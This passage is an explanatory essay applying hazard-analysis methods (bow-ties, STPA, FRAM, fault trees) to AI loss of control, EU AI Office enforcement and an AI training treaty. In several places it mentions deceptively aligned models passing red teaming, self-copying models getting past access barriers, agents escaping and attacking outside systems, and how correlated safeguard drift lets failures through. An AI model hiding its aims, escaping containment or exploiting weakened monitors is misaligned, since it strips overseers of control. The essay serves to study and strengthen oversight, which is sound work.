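The most common error is to count detection as prevention. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and interpretability tools examine what happens inside a model. Both can reveal a danger, but someone then has to change or stop the model. Of the preventive measures that Touzet and colleagues list for loss of control, only limited compute acts on the model directly. They also list deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, as a cause. Such a model may behave well during red teaming, so the same cause could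 make that safeguard fail.

Some measures are on the wrong side of the bow-tie diagram. Gipiškis and colleagues treat identity checks and output filters as mitigation, but both work before the user receives the dangerous information, so they belong on the left, with prevention. Moving them leaves no barrier on the right between a user who has the instructions and a finished weapon. Controls on the sale of dangerous materials could be one. Touzet and colleagues similarly place human oversight after the point where people have lost control, where it would help only if somebody still had a way to intervene that the agent could not block.

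Koessler and Schuett's example of a self-copying model has access barriers on both sides of the bow-tie. These could be separate barriers if, for example, one protected the training computers and the other protected the wider network. If they are the same barrier, it gives no further protection once the model has got past it. Their example of users who evade limits is sounder, because suspending an account stops the abuse from that account. The alert, the review and the suspension form one barrier, as long as the reviewer acts in time.

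### What the diagram leaves out

Bow-ties display known controls better than they reveal new hazards. Koessler and Schuett note that the method often makes existing knowledge explicit without adding to it. The three causes in the bow-tie above all come from incidents that had already happened. An analyst working in January 2026 would probably have included a model breaking out, since Koessler and Schuett had suggested in 2023 that models be isolated from networks. A misunderstanding between a developer and its contractor about whether a cable or a setting was in place is easier to overlook. Asking what could disable each barrier might have revealed it, but only if someone involved in the analysis knew how the contractor worked.

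The straight lines in a bow-tie also do not show pressures that affect several barriers at once. Lahav mentioned time pressure, which can lead a contractor to rush the set-up, a developer to skip its check, and a reviewer to postpone reading the logs. The analyst can only write "time pressure" beside each of the three boxes. Koessler and Schuett consider the method unsuitable for risks that involve complex interactions, and give competition between developers as an example.

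The method also needs an event that happens at a definite point in time, as unauthorised access does even if nobody notices it for two months. Many of the harms feared from AI develop gradually, such as job losses, the erosion of privacy, or a decline in people's ability to do work they have handed to machines. An analyst could choose an artificial top event, such as unemployment passing 10 per cent, but then a policy that kept unemployment to 9 per cent, up from 4, would count as a complete success, and one that kept it to 11 would count as a failure.

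## What does systems-theoretic analysis find in the oversight of frontier AI?

Regulators can also fail gradually, through late reports, mistaken beliefs and instructions that nobody carries out. In STPA, the analyst traces each instruction from the person who gives it to the thing it is meant to change, and then traces the information back. A good test case is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the companies behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market.

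### A power to request

An analyst would begin by listing the losses, which might be serious harm to people or infrastructure in the EU and the loss of AI services that people rely on. The loss of services is included because, as in the Vioxx analysis, keeping a useful product from people can also harm them. The corresponding hazards are that a model its developer cannot control is available in the EU, and that a model that is safe enough is unavailable.

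Under the AI Act's *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission's control action is to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

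The European Commission has stronger powers in an emergency. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a first look at the evidence indicates that the developer broke the Act. The rules have applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

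In the control structure, the Commission therefore sits above the developer, and the developer sits above the model. The Commission has no direct link to the model, so it has to get the developer to make any change.

### What the office can find out

The AI Office needs feedback to know when to act. It has at least six sources:

| Source | What the office receives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own reports | Notice that it is developing a frontier model; reports of serious incidents | The developer must have noticed the incident |
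| Requests for information | Documents and written answers | Officials must know what to ask |
| The office's own evaluation | Results of tests on the model | Needs skilled staff, time and prior consultation |
| Scientific panel | Alerts about a model's risks | A majority of the panel must agree |
| Whistleblower inbox | Anonymous reports from people who work for or with a developer | Somebody must come forward |
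| Companies that build on the model | Complaints about suspected breaches | They may see little of how the developer works |

Only the evaluation comes close to a measurement that the regulator makes for itself. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may test a model when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a risk that affects the EU as a whole. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the procedural regulation, testers can be given the source code, the model weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

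Capacity is a more obvious limit than access. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel needs a simple majority of its members, or 31 of the 60, to issue a formal alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

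The remaining sources depend largely on the developer or on people who know its work. The public can use a complaints tool, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model suppliers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, such as those about compute and test results.

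### Four unsafe control actions

With the loop drawn, the analyst takes the restriction and looks for one way in which it could be unsafe under each of STPA's four headings:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The Commission does not restrict a model whose dangerous behaviour continues in the EU |
| Given in the wrong circumstances | The Commission restricts a sound model after an incident that a contractor's mistake caused |
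| Too late | The Commission requests a restriction after the developer has published the model's weights |
| Stopped too soon | The Commission lifts a restriction when the developer promises a repair, before anyone has tested it |

The Commission might fail to act on a dangerous model because officials think each incident is isolated. Every developer reports its own incidents, and several reports may describe the same problem without anyone noticing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described something close to this in November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that the reports do not give the Commission an overall picture, that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. This leads to a requirement for a single incident register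 in which every report identifies the model, the contractor and the affected systems in the same way, so that officials can compare companies.

Officials may also know of a danger and hold back. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office planned a "constructive dialogue" with developers, and that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law. There is no evidence that the threat has influenced decisions about AI, but the analysis should include it as a possible cause of inaction. A better register would not address this pressure. It would be more suitable to require the Commission to decide in advance what evidence justifies a restriction, and to publish its reasons if it has that evidence and does not act.

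In the summer of 2026, an official with incident reports from four developers could easily have made the opposite mistake, taking a set-up error at Irregular, the developers' shared contractor, for four separate losses of control. Restricting all four models would have taken services away from customers without correcting the contractor's error. Incident reports should therefore state who set up the test and whether its safeguards were working, and officials should establish the cause before they impose a lasting restriction.

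However, establishing the cause takes time, which makes a late restriction more likely. The two requirements conflict, much as the remedies in the FMEA worksheet did. Interim measures can resolve this conflict, because the Commission can keep a model off the market for a short period while it looks for the cause.

Delays also build up before the Commission learns of an incident. If they matched those in the Medicare case, the AI Office would hear about a European incident after about twelve weeks. Officials might then hold a "structured dialogue" (a formal conversation with the developer), consult the AI Board, request access and test the model before requesting a restriction. If the developer refused, a fine would take longer still, because the developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

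Officials in Brussels could not recover the first twelve weeks by working faster. The regulator should therefore limit the total time between an incident and a decision, and divide that time between the developer and the officials. Nobody can recall published weights, so the regulator should also require developers to give notice before publishing the weights of a model under examination.

Officials could lift a restriction too soon if they mistake a developer's promise for a repair. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission can reopen proceedings for a fine if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, but it would first have to discover the breach or deception. Neither Article 93 nor the procedural regulation sets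 a criterion for lifting a restriction. An STPA team would require testers independent of the developer to repeat the test that revealed the problem, both before officials lift the restriction and some weeks after the model returns. A fixed review date would guard against the opposite error of keeping a repaired model off the market because nobody has the job of reconsidering the restriction.

STPA also covers correct actions that have no effect, and the most serious weakness the analysis finds is of this kind. The 2026 incidents happened while developers were training or testing their models. A restriction on the European market stops customers from using a model, but the developer can keep running it on its own computers, from which it may still reach European systems. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts believe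 that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during tests, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Even if courts accept that reading, the Act would begin to apply only after the model had got out. Closing this gap would require a rule on how developers isolate and supervise models before release. An analyst who derives that requirement in late 2026 has the benefit of hindsight, and lawyers had already raised the question of scope. But STPA makes the gap harder to overlook because the analyst must ask, for every control action, whether the thing it controls will respond.

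### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the office, so he probably has more direct knowledge of the requests. One set concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

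On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

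By early December the Commission did not appear to have restricted any model. That would be an unsafe omission only if a dangerous model remained available in the EU, which outsiders cannot judge. The Commission's slow pace is more concerning. It asked detailed questions about incidents more than three months after Anthropic announced its own incidents, although it had said in September that it was in close contact with both companies. It was still asking how many incidents had occurred, so it was not ready to decide which model to restrict.

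Virkkunen said that the first steps are always requests for information, and that investigations can follow. The open letter urged European leaders to make sure that evaluations follow, and then, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. Chloé Touzet, lead author of the review of risk modelling, had told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, a cautious start could contribute to late restrictions, because developers and officials would both come to expect a long exchange of letters.

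### Who would stop the model?

A request from the Commission has no effect until somebody inside the company acts on it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for that person at a frontier developer that lets AI agents write code for its own systems. They define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

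Carlucci and colleagues began with systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which Fleming introduced in a 2015 MIT thesis. Engineers use it before a system exists, when they have only a concept of operations, a document that describes who will control what. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether each safety task is assigned to someone, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary typical company, using the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other developer reports, and existing laws.

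From this document they identified 15 controllers: five AI models, four automated security mechanisms and six human roles. They then built a table of 21 rows, each recording who acts, what they do, what they act on and how they learn the result. They wrote "absent" where the sources did not provide an entry. They found about 50 points where the published description was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents described everyday enforcement, such as access controls and code review, in some detail, but contained much less on who sets policy and coordinates the controls.

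Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and producing the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, 24 hours

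The enforcement rules have a similar gap. The documents describe mechanisms that control access, limit an agent's commands, test new code and confine agents to restricted environments. Each mechanism applies a policy, but nobody has the stated job of writing that policy or noticing how it changes over time. Reviewers look at code changes one at a time, so they may approve a long series of reasonable changes that together weaken the company's security.

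Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive safety officer can allow staff to use a model temporarily before a full audit, but they found no named counterpart with authority to reduce deployment. However, another row of their table lets the same officer authorise or restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer for a model already in use, because pausing it is one of the four actions without an executor. Five rows, including both of the officer's decisions, also lack any stated feedback, so even when the documents name a decision-maker, they may not show what information that person will have.

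When public documents don't name who performs a task, someone inside the company may well be responsible for it. Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders cannot confirm who performs these duties, not that anyone has neglected them. They emphasize the risk assessments and quarterly summaries because these are legal obligations that outsiders should be able to verify.

Naming the person responsible matters more for some tasks than others. The law can hold a company responsible for a late incident report whichever employee should have sent it, but staff who see a model doing damage at night need to know whom to call to pause it. Because the imaginary company is a composite, the findings do not show which real developer has the clearest arrangements. Asking a developer's staff who holds each responsibility, as the MIT team did at NASA, would show whether responsibilities that are unassigned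 on paper are assigned in practice.

Carlucci and colleagues next applied STPA to the same company, considering eight hazards. The one they discuss most is that safeguards may not match what the model can do. This could lead to an unsafe control action in which the safety team stops an agent only after the agent has produced something harmful. They trace this to a delay in the warning reaching the team, or a delay while the team, having recognised the danger, waits for its own decision procedure. The AI Office faces the same two delays one level higher, and it usually cannot begin until the company's control loop has finished.

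### Safeguards that drift together

STPA can account for controls that weaken over time, but analysts usually start from the system as designed. To study how ordinary work gradually weakens that design, Carlucci and colleagues added the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. FRAM assumes that everyday work always varies. People take longer on some days, accept a rough answer or make an exception, usually without harm. Resonance occurs when several of these variations coincide and reinforce one another, producing a dangerous outcome even though no single person or part has failed.

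A FRAM analyst describes each activity by up to six aspects. For heating the water in the tank, they might be:

| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Cold water arrives |
| Output | Hot water |
| Precondition | The tank is full |
| Resource | Gas |
| Control | The target temperature |
| Time | Before people get up |

The analyst then connects the activities. If the building manager's output is a target temperature, that temperature becomes the control for heating the water. Finally, the analyst asks what happens when several connected activities are all near the limit of what is acceptable.

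The model of the AI company has six activities. Developers give tasks to an agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team looks for problems. In the background, one group provides computers and another sets policies. The policy group is critical because its decisions govern four of the other activities at once.

Carlucci and colleagues describe a finding they call correlated control drift, in which safeguards weaken together. Over several months, managers grant exceptions to access rules and remove alerts that have never caught a real problem. The review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows, so reviewers have less time for each change. Each of these decisions is defensible, but they all reduce the margin of safety, and they all respond to the same pressures: the wish to work faster, fatigue with false alarms,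 and growing trust in the agent. The company still has every safeguard listed in its framework, but the same problem can now pass through all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes, independently of one another. One dangerous change in a thousand then gets past all three. If each safeguard drifts until it misses 30 per cent, 27 in a thousand get past, which is 27 times as many. An inspector who examined any one safeguard would still find that it caught most dangerous changes. The number getting past all three could be even higher, because shared pressures may lead the safeguards to miss the same changes.

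This kind of drift resembles a common-cause failure, except that the cause doesn't strike at a particular moment. It also resembles the slow loss of protection at Walkerton, but Leveson's system dynamics model included the rates of such changes, while the FRAM analysis shows only how they could combine.

The study describes three other patterns:

- The company replaces the model with a more capable one, and the safeguards still fit the old one. Here the mismatch appears overnight.
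- Code written by the agent accumulates until staff and tests use it as the standard for judging new code, including any systematic errors it contains.
- Reviewers receive the agent's explanation together with its code, and tend to confirm that the two match when they should judge the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. FRAM is meant for observing work as people actually do it, but they had only documents about how it should be done. Their analysis therefore shows that a developer's safeguards could drift together, but not whether this has happened. They discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently, since AI agents do not. FRAM assumes that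 everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards.

To make feedback more informative, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly disclose how long it takes to act on an alert, how many exceptions to the rules exist and how old they are, and how the volume of AI-written code compares with reviewers' capacity. Summaries could go to the public and the full figures to an auditor bound by confidentiality, since some details would help an attacker. The figures would give regulators a sign of trouble before an incident, which incident reports cannot provide. Current AI laws do not generally require developers to disclose them.

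The researchers considered FMEA, fault trees and bow-ties but did not use them, judging them unsuited to gradual change and to problems that arise between components. That choice was reasonable, but it left the older methods untested on the same company. An FMEA team going through a developer's functions one at a time could also have asked who has the authority to pause a model. It would have been less likely to notice the drift, because each row of its worksheet assumes that the other safeguards still work as intended.

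### STPA inside a developer's safety framework

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examines how developers could use STPA themselves. He notes that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of finding hazards. He applies STPA to a company that uses an AI agent for research without knowing how far to trust it. One control action is shutting the agent down, which is the job of a responsible team. The team could fail to shut the agent down when it sends out confidential data, shut it down when nothing has happened, shut it down too late, or keep it offline long after the investigation has ended. Apart from the names, these failures are almost the same as those in the AI Office's table.

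Mylius suggests using the results to check the capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures already in safety frameworks. In the case of the late shutdown, the analysis might reveal that nobody has set a deadline for the decision. The company can then add one to its emergency procedure and measure in a drill whether staff meet it. An evaluation of the model alone would not reveal the omission.

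The analysis may require only modest effort. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it at the start. Such estimates are easier to make after the incidents than before, and the study concerned the reliability of a service, not the control of an AI agent.

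In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) test whether STPA needs changing for AI by applying it to three systems, one based on linear regression, one on reinforcement learning and one on a generative model. They conclude that its main steps carry over with a few adaptations, which they turn into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE is partly meant to connect each harm with the people who can reduce it, which is also the aim of the search for missing executors. Carlucci and colleagues likewise found that STECA and STPA needed little adaptation.

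Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2026) use STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, to describe the factors that lead to loss of control. Fillingham is an author of both this paper and the June study, so the paper is not independent support for that study.

Language models could make these analyses cheaper, and Mylius expects them to take over a growing share of the work from human experts. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to propose loss scenarios for their STPA and a separate instance to sort them into types, then reviewed the output themselves. They warn that this help can skew which scenarios an analyst considers and does not guarantee complete coverage. If a developer asked its own model to find weaknesses in that model's oversight, the developer would have even more reason to check the answers by hand.

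## How can a fault tree represent the failure of an AI treaty?

States that sign a treaty have no authority above them like the European Commission, which can fine a company that ignores it. The treaty therefore works only while the states monitor one another and respond to breaches. Many proposed AI treaties set a definite limit on training, which gives a fault tree a clear top event, a breach of that limit. The tree can build on two earlier models, one that traces the causes of an AI catastrophe and one that represents the relationship between two states in a fault tree.

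### A fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree called ASI-PATH. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree covers only superintelligence that develops from a "seed AI", a system that can repeatedly design better versions of itself.

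Directly below the top event is an AND gate with two inputs: the superintelligence gains enough power to dominate humanity, and it acts unsafely. Each input needs three conditions:

| The AI gains decisive power | The AI acts unsafely |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | People fail to give it safe goals |
| People build a seed AI | It does not make its own goals safe |
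| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

The catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Further down, the tree has more OR gates. People might build a seed AI from a new design, by copying a human brain, or in some other way. Copying a brain takes three steps (scanning it, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation), and blocking any one step closes that route but leaves the other routes open.

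Changing a single gate can reverse the conclusion drawn from a fault tree. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but their next sentence joins the two with "and". Both safeguards have to work if the gate is OR, but one is enough if it is AND. The AND gate fits their definition of containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining decisive power.

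Elsewhere they show such doubts openly, labelling one gate "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether safe goals require measures before self-improvement begins, measures while it is under way, or both. The tree contains no numbers, but they suggest that analysts calculate both versions of the gate, perhaps giving each a probability.

The tree represents governance with arrows borrowed from influence diagrams, which show how decisions affect events. Review boards could stop or defund dangerous projects, so arrows run from them to each way of building a seed AI and to the event of a developer using no containment. Other arrows represent safety research, human enhancement, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Barrett and Baum mention that a treaty could extend review boards across borders, and that boards might miss secret projects. But the tree has no branch for the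 failure of a board or a treaty, so it cannot show how either would fail.

### A fault tree of inadvertent nuclear war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) use a fault tree to examine how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what it believes is a counterattack. They base the tree on the American warning procedure and assume that Russia's is similar.

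In that procedure, a signal from one type of sensor leads to a first conference. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president. From 1977 to 1983, the American system recorded 43 to 255 first-level alarms a year, and either zero or two second-level alarms a year. Barrett and colleagues knew of one alarm in either country that had reached the third level. It occurred in 1995, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket.

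The top event has two branches joined by an OR gate. In calm periods, a launch requires a second-level alarm, its promotion to the third level, and a decision to fire. In a crisis, a first-level alarm can also be enough if nobody resolves it before the leaders must decide. The state of the relationship therefore changes which combinations of events are dangerous.

With their base assumptions, the median estimate is a 0.9 per cent chance of inadvertent war each year, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Calm periods account for about half the average risk, although much of the earlier literature focuses on crises. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent.

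Barrett and colleagues also used the tree to compare remedies:

| Measure | Median yearly risk if one country adopts it | If both do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Lower the alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Moving the submarines helps because their missiles would take longer to arrive, which gives leaders more time to identify a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. The comparison between remedies is more credible than the 0.9 per cent figure because both remedies start from the same uncertain inputs. It still depends on each side believing the other has moved its submarines.

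The model takes the chance of a crisis as given, so an alarm cannot cause a crisis and neither government can make one more or less likely. In a fault tree for an AI treaty, events in one branch are even more likely to affect the others. Governments may also be unaccustomed to this kind of analysis. According to a RAND report that also uses simple fault trees, the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

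### What the proposed treaties contain

*How to Catch a GPU* divides an AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections. Proposals differ widely even on the central rule, the compute threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). Crossing a threshold does not always break the treaty, because some proposals let developers continue under supervision or let an international laboratory train models that nobody else may train.

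A fault tree needs more detail than most treaty proposals provide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) supply a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

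| Element | Provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| Compute limits | A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Chip tracking | Owners keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a declared site; inspectors follow new chips from the factory |
| Remote sensing | States watch one another with satellites and other intelligence, and promise not to interfere |
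| Insiders | Protection and asylum for whistleblowers |
| Inspections | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country |
| Research limits | Restrictions on work that makes training cheaper or monitoring harder |
| Response to a breach | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions and, if necessary, "drastic actions" |

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus and would have to approve each inspection of a suspected site.

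### Building the tree

The tree below is an illustration based on this draft, not a published analysis. Its top event is that somebody completes an unauthorised training run above 10²⁴ FLOP while the treaty is in force. The tree includes runs by countries that never signed because the treaty is meant to prevent those too, even though they break no promise.

The top event occurs if any one of these four things happens:

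- **A non-member completes a run.** It obtains enough chips and starts training, and the members do not stop it in time.
- **A withdrawing member completes a run.** It leaves, keeps its chips and starts training, and the remaining members do not stop it in time.
- **A member completes a run without detection.** It starts training, and the others never confirm the breach. This can happen in three ways: chip tracking, remote sensing and insiders all provide no clue; a clue arrives but no inspection follows; or inspectors visit and find nothing.
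- **A member completes a run after detection.** It starts training, the others confirm the breach, and they do not stop it in time.

The tree is kept small by assuming that non-members and withdrawing states train openly. A state that trained in secret would require another branch, similar to the one for undetected breaches but without a right of inspection.

Multiplying out the gates gives six minimal cut sets:

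| Who starts the run | What else must go wrong | Would better verification help? |
|---|---|---|
| A non-member | Members do not stop a run they know about | Only by keeping chips out of its hands |
| A withdrawing member | Members do not stop a run they know about | Hardly |
| A member in breach | Members do not stop a run they know about | Only by giving earlier warning |
| A member in breach | Chip tracking, remote sensing and insiders all provide no clue | Yes |
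| A member in breach | A clue arrives, but no inspection follows | Only if the clue is convincing by itself |
| A member in breach | Inspectors find nothing | Yes |

### What the cut sets reveal

The members' failure to stop a known run appears in three of the six sets. Like the relief valve on the hot-water tank, their response protects against several causes. If a treaty provides no way to respond, this failure is certain and drops out of those three sets, leaving a single event in each. Any state willing to train in the open could then defeat the treaty, however good the monitoring was. Scher and colleagues likewise write that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, and they rely on export controls and enforcement for those.

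Their response would work less well against the United States and China than against other states. They expect that a coalition led by these two countries could persuade or pressure almost everyone else. By the same reasoning, nobody could easily pressure the two leaders. If either withdrew, the remaining members might have no realistic way to stop it, so its withdrawal alone would come close to defeating the treaty. A tree with one box for "a member withdraws" does not show this difference, so an analyst should draw separate boxes for the strongest states.

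A vote in the council is another near-single failure. Suppose satellites, chip records and an insider all point to the same secret data centre in China. China can refuse consent to the inspection, and the three sources then have little effect if other governments will not act on an unconfirmed suspicion. The draft partly protects against this by letting the United States and China run their own verification programmes, so either may become convinced without an inspection. It also acknowledges that no agreement can stop a state from acting in what it considers self-defence. Smaller members without satellites depend more on the vote.

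Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. Adopting that rule would stop a single member from vetoing an inspection, even in a council of two, because one vote is only half. Someone would still have to request the inspection, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

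The cut set with the most events is less safe than it looks. It requires chip tracking, remote sensing and insiders all to fail, but a government could weaken all three by putting the run in a military data centre. Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites and recognise that foreign intelligence may not reach inside military facilities. Staff there would also take greater risks by speaking out. This common-cause failure shortens the set from four events to two: a member starts a run and hides it on a military site.

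The table also shows that some verification spending can achieve little. If undetected breaches made up a quarter of the total risk, perfect detection would remove at most that quarter, and probably less, because some of the exposed breaches would continue openly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) deliberately assesses only the technical feasibility of verification and enforcement, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Such work can show whether inspectors would find the chips, but a treaty's designers also need to know whether governments would let the inspectors in and act on what they found.

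Chip tracking is a partial exception because it can prevent a run as well as reveal one. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, a non-member will find it harder to buy enough of them. A government that could afford only one improvement to verification would therefore have a reason to start with chip tracking, although it wouldn't cover chips that a country already owns.

### Events in the wrong order

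An AND gate shows that two events both occurred, but not which came first. This matters in a treaty because a response stops a run only if it arrives before the training ends. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If larger clusters work equally efficiently, the time falls in proportion:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
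|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | A little over a day | Probably relatively easy |

The sites that are easiest to find therefore allow the least time to respond. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused state five days to explain itself, in which time a cluster of 10,000 chips could have finished several prohibited runs. Permanent monitoring inside declared data centres would give earlier warning. The limit is also deliberately low, partly to leave a safety margin, and a run a hundred times larger than the limit would occupy the same cluster for about four months.

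The nuclear war model deals with this kind of race by turning it into a basic event: an alarm lasts longer than the time available for a decision. If alarms take y minutes to resolve on average, and leaders have w minutes, the model gives the chance of an unresolved alarm as

P = e^(−w/y)

The formula assumes that an alarm is equally likely to be resolved in each remaining minute. For a treaty, w would be the training time left after detection and y the average time needed to stop a run. If y is 30 days, a run with 12 days left would finish before it was stopped about 67 per cent of the time, and one with 117 days left about 2 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, because governments do not make decisions at a steady rate, but they show why early detection matters even when eventual detection is certain.

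Engineers have also developed dynamic gates for fault trees. A priority-AND gate produces its output only if its inputs occur in a stated order, such as training ending before sanctions arrive. A functional dependency gate lets one event trigger others. Both gates make the analysis harder because the analyst has to find dangerous sequences of events as well as dangerous combinations.

Treaty members may also withdraw because others have caught them breaching the treaty. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency used intelligence from member states to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which it suspected of concealing plutonium production. Within weeks, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision but left in 2003. In the treaty tree, a similar discovery would rule out the branch for undetected breaches but make the withdrawal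 branch more likely.

Other members might leave too. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders weighing the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A functional dependency gate represents this poorly because its trigger normally makes the other event certain, whereas a discovered breach only makes withdrawal more likely.

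An event tree is better suited to the problem because it follows events forward from a starting point. Here it begins when a member starts a prohibited run:

| Does a clue emerge? | Does an inspection confirm it? | Does the response arrive in time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | The run finishes in secret |
| Yes | No | – | The run may finish under suspicion, and rivals may prepare to leave |
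| Yes | Yes | No | The run finishes in the open |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The run stops, and the member either stays or withdraws |

The analyst can give withdrawal a different probability in each row. The table also shows that the treaty may still fail after a run is stopped. The fault tree cannot show this because stopping the run prevents its top event. But an event tree does not loop back, so if the member withdraws and tries again, the analyst has to start another tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event can depend on several others. These could link a discovered breach to withdrawals by several states, but they require many estimates that experts find hard to provide.

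### Failure without a breach

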